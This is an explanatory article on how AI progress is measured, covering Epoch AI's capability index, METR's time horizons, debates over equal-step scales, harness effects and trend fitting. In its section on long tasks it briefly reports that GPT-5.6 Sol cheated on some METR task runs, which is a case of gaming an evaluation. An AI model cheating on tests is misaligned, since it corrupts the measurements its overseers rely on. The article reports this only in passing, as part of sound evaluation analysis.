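The formula lets us compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take. For example, two benchmarks might both have slopes of 1, with the difficulty of the easier one set to 0.

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | Not tested | −1 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
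| New | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

The middle model is 2 units above the easier benchmark and 1 unit below the harder one, so the harder benchmark's difficulty is 3. The new model is 1 unit above that, at 4. It is 5 units above the old model, although the two have no test in common.

In practice nobody knows the slopes or difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores that covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit used no information about release dates or computing power, so it did not assume the roughly straight line that appears when its results are plotted over time.

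Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version of the fit, which gives each model a range of plausible capabilities instead of a single best value. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores, after normalisation, fall between 0.1 and 0.9. Scores near 0 or 1 show little about how capable a model is, since any model far above a benchmark's difficulty scores almost 1.

In this formula, the size of the unit is as arbitrary as the zero, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope changes no predicted score. The Rosetta paper set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep those anchors as new benchmarks arrive.

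Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on the older scale and GPT-5 about 2.65, so one old unit equals roughly 24 ECI points. Both scales preserve the relative sizes of gaps between scores, if the link function is right. Percentage differences between scores are not meaningful, and they change with the scale. GPT-5's score is 46 percent higher than Claude's on the older scale but 15 percent higher on the ECI.

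One number per model also hides specialisation. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small programming model, and Falcon-40B, a much larger general model, both had an ECI of about 104, but Qwen scored 66 percent on GSM8K and Falcon scored 25 percent. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models may get a low index despite being very capable in their own field.

### Placing people on the scale

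A capability score of 2.65 or 150 means little to most readers, so researchers have tried to show human levels alongside the models' scores. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) treated groups of people as if they were models. It collected their published benchmark scores, sorted them into tiers and ran the fit again.

| Group or model | Capability on the older scale |
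|---|---|
| Top performer | 4.53 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Average human | 0.55 |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, came out between a single expert and a committee.

By these figures, the steps from an average human to a domain expert and from a domain expert to a top performer are each 1.99 units. The evidence for the second step is thin because the top-performer mark comes from two scores of 90 percent, one by a top player on an image benchmark and one by a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medallist's score covered problems of every level, but the lab entered it only for the hardest level. Most of the other tiers have two to four scores each.

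The lab also had to leave out 8 of the 38 benchmarks because including them all ranked average humans above domain experts. Researchers have mostly tested ordinary people on common-sense tasks, which are easy for people but were long hard for machines. The fit estimates difficulty mainly from the machines' results, so answering questions that most people find trivial greatly raised ordinary people's scores. Experts' scores got no such boost because they had mainly taken hard science tests.

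Leaving out the benchmarks that don't fit produces a sensible order only by removing the evidence against it. The lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), scores every test-taker on four abilities and allows each benchmark to depend on them in different proportions. One axis cannot represent both people and machines, because most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

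| Ability | Best models compared with people, late August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | Probably above average humans, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities (long practical tasks) | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering | Unclear, since nobody has tested recent models |

The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than the single-axis version. But only 6 percent of the possible scores exist, and the fit did not produce a single solution until the lab added assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently, with the best models still below the average human on abstract puzzles.

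### METR's time horizon

METR avoids an abstract unit by measuring tasks in human working time. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, describes the set of 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 are mostly programming tasks lasting from about a minute to 30 hours, and 7 are research problems of at least eight hours. METR paid skilled people, whom it calls baseliners, to do the longer tasks and timed them. It then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

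P = σ(α(log h − log t))

P is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes people, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which P is 50 percent. The curve follows Epoch's formula, with the logarithm of h as the model's capability and the logarithm of t as the task's difficulty. Unlike Epoch, METR measures difficulty by timing people instead of inferring it from the models' scores.

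The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. Suppose h is four hours and α is 0.7 for each doubling of task length. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter, so the model's chance of success is σ(1.4), or 80 percent, and its 80 percent horizon is one hour. On a 16-hour task its chance is 20 percent. A person who needs reliable work would care more about the one-hour figure, and for work where mistakes have serious consequences, even 80 percent may be far too low.

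### Few long tasks, and slow baseliners

The horizon is easy to understand, but for the strongest models it depends on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the best models of 2025 had their horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60 percent of the tasks that took one to two hours, yet its estimated 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes. It failed all six tasks between two and four hours long, mostly cybersecurity contests, and those failures pulled the whole curve down. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 95 percent interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of 11.

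Scoring rules can affect the result as much as the tasks do. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. Anyone who plots only one of these values has to say which scoring rule produced it.

Witkin's main complaint is about the human times. METR found its baseliners mostly through its employees' contacts and had about three successful attempts per task. It paid baseliners by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most of them could still earn more by working slowly. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the baseliners. A model with a five-hour horizon based on the baseliners' times might therefore do only what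 a person who knew the code could finish in an hour.

If every human time is too long by the same factor, the error doesn't change the trend. Dividing all the times by 10 divides every horizon by 10 but leaves the doubling time the same. Witkin replies that the error is probably not constant, because experts may save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, which have less room for improvement.

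If the baseliners' times are right for one-minute tasks but eight times too long for eight-hour ones, then apparent growth in models' horizon from one minute to eight hours (8.9 doublings) is really growth from one minute to one hour (5.9 doublings). The measured trend is then about 1.5 times as fast as the real one. METR's recordings also show an error in the opposite direction. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which makes short tasks look too long and flattens the trend. Nobody has measured which error is larger, and METR's published intervals cover neither, because METR calculates them as if the human times were exact.

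The tasks also leave out much of what makes real work hard. A computer scores them, they involve no other people, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. METR rated its tasks for messiness, meaning how much they resemble real work in ways like these, and in the original study no model completed more than 30 percent of the messier half. Witkin concludes that the graph cannot be saved. His evidence is a strong reason not to read "five hours" as what a typical engineer does in five hours. It is a weaker objection to comparing two models that attempted the same tasks, since slow baseliners do not change which model completed more of them.

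### Gregory Lewis's argument

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis argued that none of these measures provides an interval scale of AI capability, on which steps of the same size always represent the same improvement. Inferring general capability from a measurement depends on two relationships, one between the measurement and whatever it measures, and one between that and general capability. Loose relationships are good enough for ranking, since the person with the higher mark in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics, but comparing the sizes of gaps requires both to be nearly exact.

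Football shows how the second link can fail. A stopwatch measures running speed on a ratio scale, and faster players are better on average, but nobody would say that a player who runs 10 percent faster is 10 percent better at football.

Lewis's objection to the ECI is that its equal steps come from the link function. A little algebra shows why the data cannot supply them. With α = 1, Epoch's formula can also take the form

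score = K/(K + L)

where K is e^C and L is e^D. Three models with capabilities C of 1, 2 and 3 then have K values of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Both versions predict exactly the same scores, so no benchmark result could favour one over the other. If the models appeared in successive years, progress would be steady on a graph of C and accelerating on a graph of K.

Choosing C over K is a convention. Even after that choice, the fit requires assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifts and stretches. Lewis doubts that chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks all relate to general capability in the same way. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the data would determine only the order of the models.

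METR's fit makes a similar assumption, which can lower a model's horizon when its results improve. When Lewis changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at all the short tasks it had failed, its horizon fell by about 25 percent. The fit uses a single slope for both short and long tasks, so the extra successes made the best-fitting curve steeper. The curve then crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length, although the model's results on long tasks had not changed.

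Lewis then compared the two famous graphs. On METR's tasks, the logarithm of a model's horizon is nearly proportional to its raw score, and each extra 6 percentage points goes with about one doubling of the horizon. A simplified test shows how such a relation can arise. Suppose ten tasks take people 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 minutes, and a model solves every task up to some length. Its horizon is 16 minutes if it solves five tasks, 32 if it solves six, and 64 if it solves seven. Each additional task raises the score by 10 points and doubles the horizon.

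The horizon and the ECI are also closely related. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that capability on its scale predicts the logarithm of the horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). In the fitted formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points. A straight line on Epoch's graph and an exponential on METR's therefore show nearly the same trend on different scales.

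METR timed people and found that task lengths spread over a huge range, so it did not choose this relation. Lewis suggests that the relation reflects how people work. Suppose each extra step of difficulty doubles the time a person needs, and one worker is always twice as fast as another. Tasks of difficulty 1 to 4 take the slower worker 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the faster one half as long. When a machine advances from difficulty 3 to difficulty 4, its horizon rises from four hours to eight if measured against the slower worker, and from two to four if measured against the faster one. The horizon doubles in both cases, although the machine has gained only one step of difficulty. Psychologists' models of how long people take to answer test questions have roughly this form.

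Lewis compares two successive versions of one model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. On an axis marked in minutes, the step between them is 426 minutes, which is larger than the distance from zero to Opus 4.5. If minutes measured capability evenly, this one update would have been a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI. On a logarithmic axis, the same step is 1.3 doublings, while going from a one-second task to 293 minutes takes 14.1 doublings.

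The example is partly unfair, as Lewis acknowledges. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and its horizon was very uncertain. Measured by the 80 percent horizon, the step was only about 40 percent as large as all the earlier growth. But any exponential trend eventually produces steps like this on a linear axis, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones.

### Replies in favour of equal steps

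Epoch AI maintains that its scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also says that other important quantities, such as the time horizon, may not be linear in ECI points. On this view the two graphs do not conflict, because each correctly shows a different quantity.

On a given benchmark, equal steps on Epoch's scale multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, provided that the benchmark follows the curve. With ARC-AGI's slope, 10 more points of capability multiply the odds by about 8 wherever the model starts, so a model at 10 percent rises to 48 percent and one at 50 percent rises to 89 percent. Lewis's objection still applies to the inference from answering questions to capability in general.

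The exact curve seems to matter less when many benchmarks are combined. The *Rosetta Stone* paper also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and it fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve did. On a single benchmark, the two give very different results. The steps from 27 to 88 percent and from 88 to 99.3 percent are equal on the logistic curve, but the first is more than five times the second on the straight line. With many benchmarks of different difficulty, most models have some scores in the middle of the range, where the two curves are similar. Lewis regards the choice of one common curve as a minor issue that would not change the broad picture. His deeper objection is that different benchmarks may need different curves, which is harder to test because most benchmarks have too few scores to show the exact shape of their curves.

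METR's defenders argue instead that time is a natural unit. An hour is the same length for every task, employers pay for it, and a horizon of zero has an obvious meaning. The ten-task example supports them. If the tester added five more tasks of about 32 minutes, the raw scores would change a great deal, but a model that can handle tasks of up to 64 minutes would still have a horizon of 64 minutes. Unlike the raw score, the horizon doesn't depend on how the tester spaced the tasks, provided there are enough of them.

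A METR employee, commenting on *How to game the METR plot* in a personal capacity, also showed that other curves give the same exponential trend, which answers the charge that the logistic curve created it. The employee said the trend arises because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate. This explanation supports Lewis's point that steady gains in one unit are exponential gains in the other.

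The case for using time as the unit is strongest for practical questions about duration, such as how long a job an employer can hand over. That employer needs a horizon in hours, measured against their own staff. The case is much weaker when the horizon stands for capability in general. A commenter on the same post pointed out that Opus 4.5 completed 75 percent of METR's tasks, GPT-5 70 percent and o3 66 percent, while Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. If three human programmers got those scores, few people would call the highest scorer three times as capable as the lowest.

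Lewis has shown that current measurements don't determine the size of the steps, but he hasn't proved that no interval scale could ever exist. He compares this problem to early thermometers. Mercury and alcohol don't expand perfectly evenly as they warm, and each deviates differently, so the two kinds of thermometer gave different results for which temperature differences were equal. Physicists eventually settled the matter with better instruments and a theory of heat. There is no comparable theory of intelligence yet, and the results of different intelligence measures differ far more than those of the two thermometers did.

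### Elo ratings, task demands and money

Elo ratings, which chess players use, take their unit from contests. If two players have ratings S₁ and S₂, the first player's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^((S₂ − S₁)/400))

On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76 percent. The expected score follows the same logistic curve as before, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. The scale's zero is arbitrary, but converting each rating S to 10^(S/400) gives a strength with a true zero. A player with twice another's strength, which corresponds to a lead of about 120 points, has twice the odds against any given opponent.

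Elo suits games because being good at a game is almost the same as winning it. But it can fail even in games. The best chess programs, for example, make so few mistakes that they would mostly draw from the normal starting position, so organisers of computer tournaments begin from unbalanced positions to separate them. Outside games, the link between ability and winning is much looser. A model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 programming contests has odds of 999 to 1, but it may be only slightly better at every task. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style leaderboards such as WebDev Arena out of its index because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

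Another approach rates what each task requires before any model attempts it. Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed scales of this kind in 2025, with written rubrics for demands such as reasoning, attention and specialist knowledge. A model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. Unlike ECI scores, the levels do not change when new models take the tests, and each demand can have its own line on the plot. Anyone using the scales still has to show from the rubrics why the step from level 2 to level 3 should be treated as equal to the step from 3 to 4.

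Money has a true zero and a unit that everyone uses, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress. They measure consequences that people already care about. Money is a good unit for questions about the economy, but a poor one for telling whether models have improved, because prices depend on much more than capability. Suppose a model saves a firm $1,000 of work a month and its only supplier charges $800. When a rival releases an equally good model, the price falls to $100. Revenue per customer falls by seven-eighths, although neither model has become worse.

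### Claims that survive a change of unit

Some statements about AI progress are true in every unit that ranks the models in the same order, while others depend on which unit is chosen.

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| This model is better than last year's | Yes |
| Models passed the experts' score in March | Yes, if both took the same tasks |
| This year's gain was larger than last year's | Only in units with matching steps |
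| Progress is exponential | Only in units with matching steps and the same zero |
| This model completes half of the tasks that take people 12 hours | Yes, because the claim names its own unit |

Suppose the best models of three successive years have time horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. Progress is accelerating if measured in hours, since the gains are 1 and then 2. It is steady if measured in doublings, since both gains are 1, or in METR's raw scores, since both are about 6 percentage points. If the horizons were 1, 2 and 8 hours, the second gain would be larger in all three units. Someone could devise a scale on which the two gains were equal, but would need a reason for using it.

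The choice of unit can determine whether a company has crossed a safety threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes an Anthropic threshold that depends partly on whether capabilities are advancing at double the expected rate. If the company expects each year's gain to equal the previous year's, a horizon that grows from 1 to 2 to 4 hours over two years reaches double the expected rate on an axis marked in hours, because it gains 2 hours in the second year instead of 1. The same would happen every year that the horizon kept doubling. On an axis marked in doublings, the horizon would gain one doubling each year, so it would never exceed the expected rate.

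## Choosing the data points and fitting the trend

Epoch AI's and METR's graphs use different units, but both require choosing which models to include, what date to give each, and which line to fit to them. These choices can move a forecast by a year or more.

### Which date to give a model

A model has at least four possible dates: the end of its training, its first use inside the company, its announcement and its public release. If the delay between training and release is constant, using release dates moves the line to the right without changing its slope. If the delay grows over time, the slope changes too.

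Suppose a company finishes models in January, July and the following January, with time horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours. It tests each model for longer than the last, so it releases them one, three and nine months after finishing them, in February, October and the following October. The horizon doubles every six months by completion date, but on a graph by release date the first doubling appears to take 8 months and the second 12.

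Release dates work well for studying AI's effect on jobs, since customers can't use a model before its release. The date of first internal use fits better when the question is whether AI is speeding up AI research, but companies rarely publish it, and METR gives time horizons only for public models.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it includes unreleased models. Those models also make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in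 2027*, someone could argue that from the public models alone.

Adding unreleased models can also create a false acceleration if the graph dates them by the end of training but dates older models by release. Suppose each year's model scores 10 points higher than the last and is released three months after its training ends. If the newest model is plotted at the end of its training, it appears to have gained 10 points in nine months, a rate of about 13 a year. Using the same kind of date for every model avoids this error.

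### Every model or only the best

A trend line fitted to every model describes the typical release, including small, cheap models that their developers never meant to be the best. Most forecasters want the trend among the most capable models at each date. Only 17 of the 33 models in METR's first set of time horizons set the record when they were released.

The frontier tends to overstate ability, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high. If three models all have a true horizon of 4 hours but are measured at 3, 4 and 6 hours, the frontier is 6 hours. When companies release more models each year, the highest measurement tends to be further above the true value, so the line rises a little faster than ability does.

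Gaps in testing have the opposite effect. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR page that hosts the graph, warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models. In August 2026 the page still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If one of those was the best model of its month, the plotted frontier has a flat stretch because METR had not yet tested that model.

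### One model, two scores

The height of a point can be as uncertain as its date. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness.

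| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra's score depended more on the harness than on reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort on the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points. The article also says that the press, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The gain from Sol to Astra is 55 points when both use that harness, compared with 92 points in the mismatched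 comparison.

Sol would have gained from better software too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, describes a harness that retained Sol's reasoning and condensed its conversations. If Sol's score also tripled on the games used for the 7.8 percent result, it would be about 23 percent, and a line drawn only from runs of this kind would rise by about 77 points.

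ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares companies' models under identical conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. The adapter is probably fairer for comparisons with people, who also remember what they were thinking a move earlier. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels. A graph by year can show both series, as long as no line joins a point in one to a point in the other.

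Changing the harness doesn't always help the newer model. METR ran five models on the same tasks with its old harness, Vivaria, and its new one, Inspect. With the change to Inspect, the horizon of GPT-4o, from 2024, fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, rose from 122 minutes to 164. Growth between the two models was therefore 13-fold with Vivaria and 27-fold with Inspect, a difference of about one doubling. Much of this difference may be chance, since the two harnesses gave nearly equal horizons for the three models that METR ran on a larger set of tasks.

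Spending per task needs the same care. Astra's costs on the Standard harness fell as its scores rose, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it sooner, but on many benchmarks spending more raises the score. Suppose one year's model scores 40 percent at $1 per task and 60 percent at $100, and the next year's model scores 50 and 70 percent. The gain is 10 points at either budget, but plotting the first year's $1 run against the second year's $100 run would show a gain of 30. To avoid this, the plotter can use the same budget for every year or draw separate lines for cheap and expensive runs.

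### When the tasks or the calculations change

As benchmarks become less useful, their makers replace easy or faulty tasks with harder ones. Scores from the old and new sets then measure different things, even when the unit has the same name. METR did this in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

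METR re-tested 14 of the 33 models. The time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. The table compares the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with GPT-5, which came out 29 months later.

| Tasks used | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old set for both | 5.4 minutes | 138 minutes | 6.2 months |
| New set for both | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 4.9 months |
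| Old set for GPT-4, new set for GPT-5 | 5.4 minutes | 214 minutes | 5.5 months |

The last row is what a plotter gets by adding new results to an old graph, and it matches neither set of tasks. METR could not avoid this entirely. It had no new results for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so their horizons in its long series still come from the old tasks. If the new tasks would have lowered those horizons as they lowered GPT-4's, the long series starts too high and understates the growth rate.

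On 3 March 2026, METR made a different kind of correction, keeping the tasks the same and changing only how it fitted each model's success curve. In a post later that month, METR (2026) explains that its calculation had penalized steep curves. This made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent. METR could recalculate all the horizons from the results it already had.

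The correction has a modest effect on the trend. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it doubles 6.2 times in 18 months. Taking 20 percent off the last point removes a third of a doubling and lengthens the average doubling time to about 94 days. A chart on Dror Poleg's website shows a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, compared with the 131 days METR had published in January. The chart uses a later METR results file with models up to April 2026.

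Individual points are much less stable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Using only METR's private tasks lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this excludes a few public tasks in machine-learning research. On four of those tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50 percent of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine. But including or excluding a handful of tasks still changes this model's estimated horizon by three-quarters of a doubling, or about three months of progress at the pace since 2023.

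### Straight line, exponential or S-curve

The simplest curve is a straight line, which adds the same amount each year. For horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours in successive half-years, the best-fitting straight line starts at minus one hour and predicts 17 hours for the next half-year. An exponential doubles in a fixed time *d*, so it becomes a straight line if the plotter takes logarithms:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *t*/*d*

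Here *h* is the horizon, *t* is the date and *a* sets the starting level. This curve fits the five points exactly and predicts 32 hours. A hyperbola rises even faster and reaches infinity on a particular date. METR compared all three on models from 2019 to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better than the other two.

Many processes grow exponentially at first and later level off, forming an S-curve. Until the bend, an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential. The S-curve in this made-up example can never exceed 64 hours.

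| Half-years from the start | Exponential | S-curve with a limit of 64 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.1 |
| 6 | 64 | 36.9 |
| 8 | 256 | 54.9 |

For two years, measurements as imprecise as METR's could not distinguish the exponential from the S-curve. METR rejects the S-curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the early data would produce very different estimates of the limit. The second reason is a good argument against forecasting with a fitted S-curve, but neither it nor the exponential's good fit so far shows that there is no limit.

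### METR's doubling times

Even if everyone agrees that the trend is exponential, the estimated doubling time depends on which years are included in the fit. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues, who introduced the time horizon, reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and thought the pace might have quickened in 2024. METR's January 2026 announcement gives a separate doubling time for each starting year. The last column shows how long the time horizon would take at each rate to grow from 12 hours (Opus 4.6, February 2026) to a working month of 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings.

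| Period | Doubling time | METR's interval | From 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, old tasks | 196 days | 162 to 223 | 24 months |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 16 months |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | None given | 11 months |

The trends therefore reach one working month in January 2027, June 2027 or early 2028. A short window reflects a real change in pace sooner, but it relies on few models. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first hint of a faster pace in 2024 relied on six data points. A long window averages out chance variation in individual models' results, but it would be slow to reflect a lasting change.

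The starting point also adds uncertainty. With the 131-day doubling time, the wait is 6 months if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 60.6 hours and 21 months if it was 5.3 hours. Since Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, a forecast should start from the fitted line's value for February 2026 rather than from the model's result.

METR published a new round of results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The horizon's rise from 12 hours in February to 40 in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about 120 days per doubling. Both doubling times lie between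 METR's estimates for the trend since 2023 and the trend since 2024. The 120-day figure is rough because METR had again added longer tasks, so the two horizons come from different task sets.

### The dispute over 2024

Epoch AI's index also seems to bend upwards in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits two straight lines that meet at a break, and the best-fitting break date was April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 after, or about 8 and 17 points a year on the published index. This 1.95-fold acceleration is just under the twofold change that the paper had set as its threshold for a detection.

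When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied the test to simulated data without any acceleration, the test falsely detected acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. The case for a real acceleration therefore depends on other evidence. One likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up at about that time, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four.

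Epoch AI later checked several measures and found that three had accelerated. All three consist mainly of mathematics and programming, which companies can easily use for training and where a computer can check the answers. WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark, showed no acceleration. It allows no external tools, and Epoch AI has only about a year of its results from before reasoning models, too little to detect most breaks in the trend.

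Gregory Lewis, who doubts that either measure has equal steps, offers another explanation for the bend. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models more sharply than older ones, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. Epoch's formula estimates each benchmark's slope, which should correct for this, but the fit also pulls steep slopes downwards to keep the estimates stable. If a benchmark's true slope is 2 and the fit estimates it as 1.5, a model that gains 1 unit of capability appears to gain 1.33. As steeper benchmarks replace older ones, the index would accelerate even if models improved at a constant rate.

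METR's tasks could produce the same bend. The shortest quarter are mostly single steps, and the rest are mostly longer jobs that require many correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes 12 percent of 20-step jobs. If it improves to 95 percent, it gains 5 points on the single steps and 24 on the long jobs. Lewis observes that models' scores on METR's tasks began to rise faster at about 25 percent, close to the score a model would get by completing only the single-step tasks. On this account, the agreement between the two graphs is weak evidence, because in both of them models began to face harder tests, which separate them more sharply, at about the same time.

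If the acceleration is real, the trend should bend at a particular date, whereas an artefact of the tests would make it bend at a particular level of difficulty. Weaker models that reached 25 percent on METR's tasks only in 2025 could help to distinguish the two explanations. If their scores began rising faster in spring 2024, the acceleration is probably real. If the scores began rising faster when the models reached the longer tasks, Lewis is probably right. The comparison is imperfect because smaller companies also adopted reasoning training later.

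A cleaner test would give models from 2021 to 2026 one fixed set of tasks, with similar slopes from the easiest to the hardest. WeirdML V2 is the closest so far, and its straight line fits Lewis's explanation, but one year of earlier results is too little to settle whether that explanation is right. On current evidence, progress in checkable mathematics and programming probably did speed up, but neither graph establishes by how much.

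### What calendar time stands for

The year on the horizontal axis stands in for the inputs that drive progress and have grown over time, mainly computing power, spending and the number of researchers. A trend by year will continue only while those inputs, and the gains they produce, keep growing as before.

The *Rosetta Stone* paper offers a way to separate two of them. It models capability as

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

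where *F* is the computation used in training and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms. By its central estimate, *b* rises by 0.30 units a year, out of a total rise of 0.55 at the frontier. Growth in computation accounts for the remaining 0.25. Since the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units, we can work out what a slowdown in computation would do.

| Growth in training computation | Doubling time if algorithms improve as before | Doubling time if algorithms slow in proportion |
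|---|---|---|
| As before | 4.1 months | 4.1 months |
| Half the exponential rate | 5.3 months | 8.2 months |
| None | 7.6 months | No growth |

The last column matters because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also use computing power. The true effect probably lies between the columns. The inputs are also uncertain. The figure for algorithms alone ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, depending on which of Meta's model families the paper uses to estimate *k*, so the 7.6 months could be anywhere from 4.5 to 23.

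A slowdown could also come from how companies divide their computing. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027 because companies cannot keep raising reinforcement learning's share of computation so quickly. If a company's total computation grows fourfold in a year while that share rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, computation for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold. Once the share reaches 50 percent, it can at most double, and after that computation for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total.

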